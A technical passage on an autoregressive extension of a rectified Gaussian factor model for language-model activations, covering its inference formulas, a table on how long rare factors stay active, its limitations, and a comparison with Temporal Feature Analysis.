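Harva and Kabán also derived a version of their model for time series, which they tested on artificial data. It is a first-order autoregressive model, meaning that each value depends on the one before. A standard way to write this for one factor at token t is

rₜ = m + γ(rₜ₋₁ − m) + noise, with sₜ = max(0, rₜ)

where γ is the correlation between neighbouring values of r. If the noise has variance (1 − γ²)w, then r has mean m and variance w at every token, as before. The factor is still a rectified Gaussian with the same share of zeros, but its values now persist.

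Inference changes surprisingly little. With a factorised posterior, the two-piece formula still applies, but these values replace the prior mean and variance:

m + γ(E[rₜ₋₁] + E[rₜ₊₁] − 2m)/(1 + γ²) and w(1 − γ²)/(1 + γ²)

A token between two legal tokens therefore starts with a higher expected value for the legal factor.

For rare factors, though, this kind of persistence is weaker than it looks. The table shows the model applied to a factor active on 1% of tokens.

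| γ | Chance that an active factor is still active at the next token | Average length of an active stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 54% | 2 tokens |
| 0.99 | 85% | 7 tokens |
| 0.999 | 95% | 21 tokens |

Rare factors are usually only slightly above zero when they are active, so a small random change switches them off. For a factor to stay active for 500 tokens on average, γ would have to be about 0.999998. Even then, many active stretches would be very short and a few would be extremely long, which doesn't describe a contract well. A separate on-off switch that stays on with probability 0.998 at each token would give the same average much more naturally.

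The time-series version has other limits too:

- It leaves the factors independent of each other, so it doesn't help with dogs and animals.
- Its distribution is the same at every position, so it can't represent activations that become more complex as a text goes on.
- Neighbouring tokens need each other's latest values, which makes parallel computation harder. When γ is close to 1, information also spreads slowly, because each update moves it by only one token.
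- It uses the next token as well as the previous one. In most language models, an activation vector can't depend on later tokens, so the inferred code could include information the network didn't yet have. In "the bank of the river", for example, the code for "bank" might include a river feature before the network has read "river". Using only earlier tokens would avoid this.

In Lubana and colleagues' Temporal Feature Analysis, a learned attention mechanism predicts part of each activation vector from earlier tokens, and a sparse code describes only the part that is new. The prior treats only this new part as uncorrelated over time. A rectified factor model might fit the new part better than it fits the whole vector, but slow-changing information, such as that the text is a contract, would mostly end up in the predicted part, where the rectified factors couldn't explain it.
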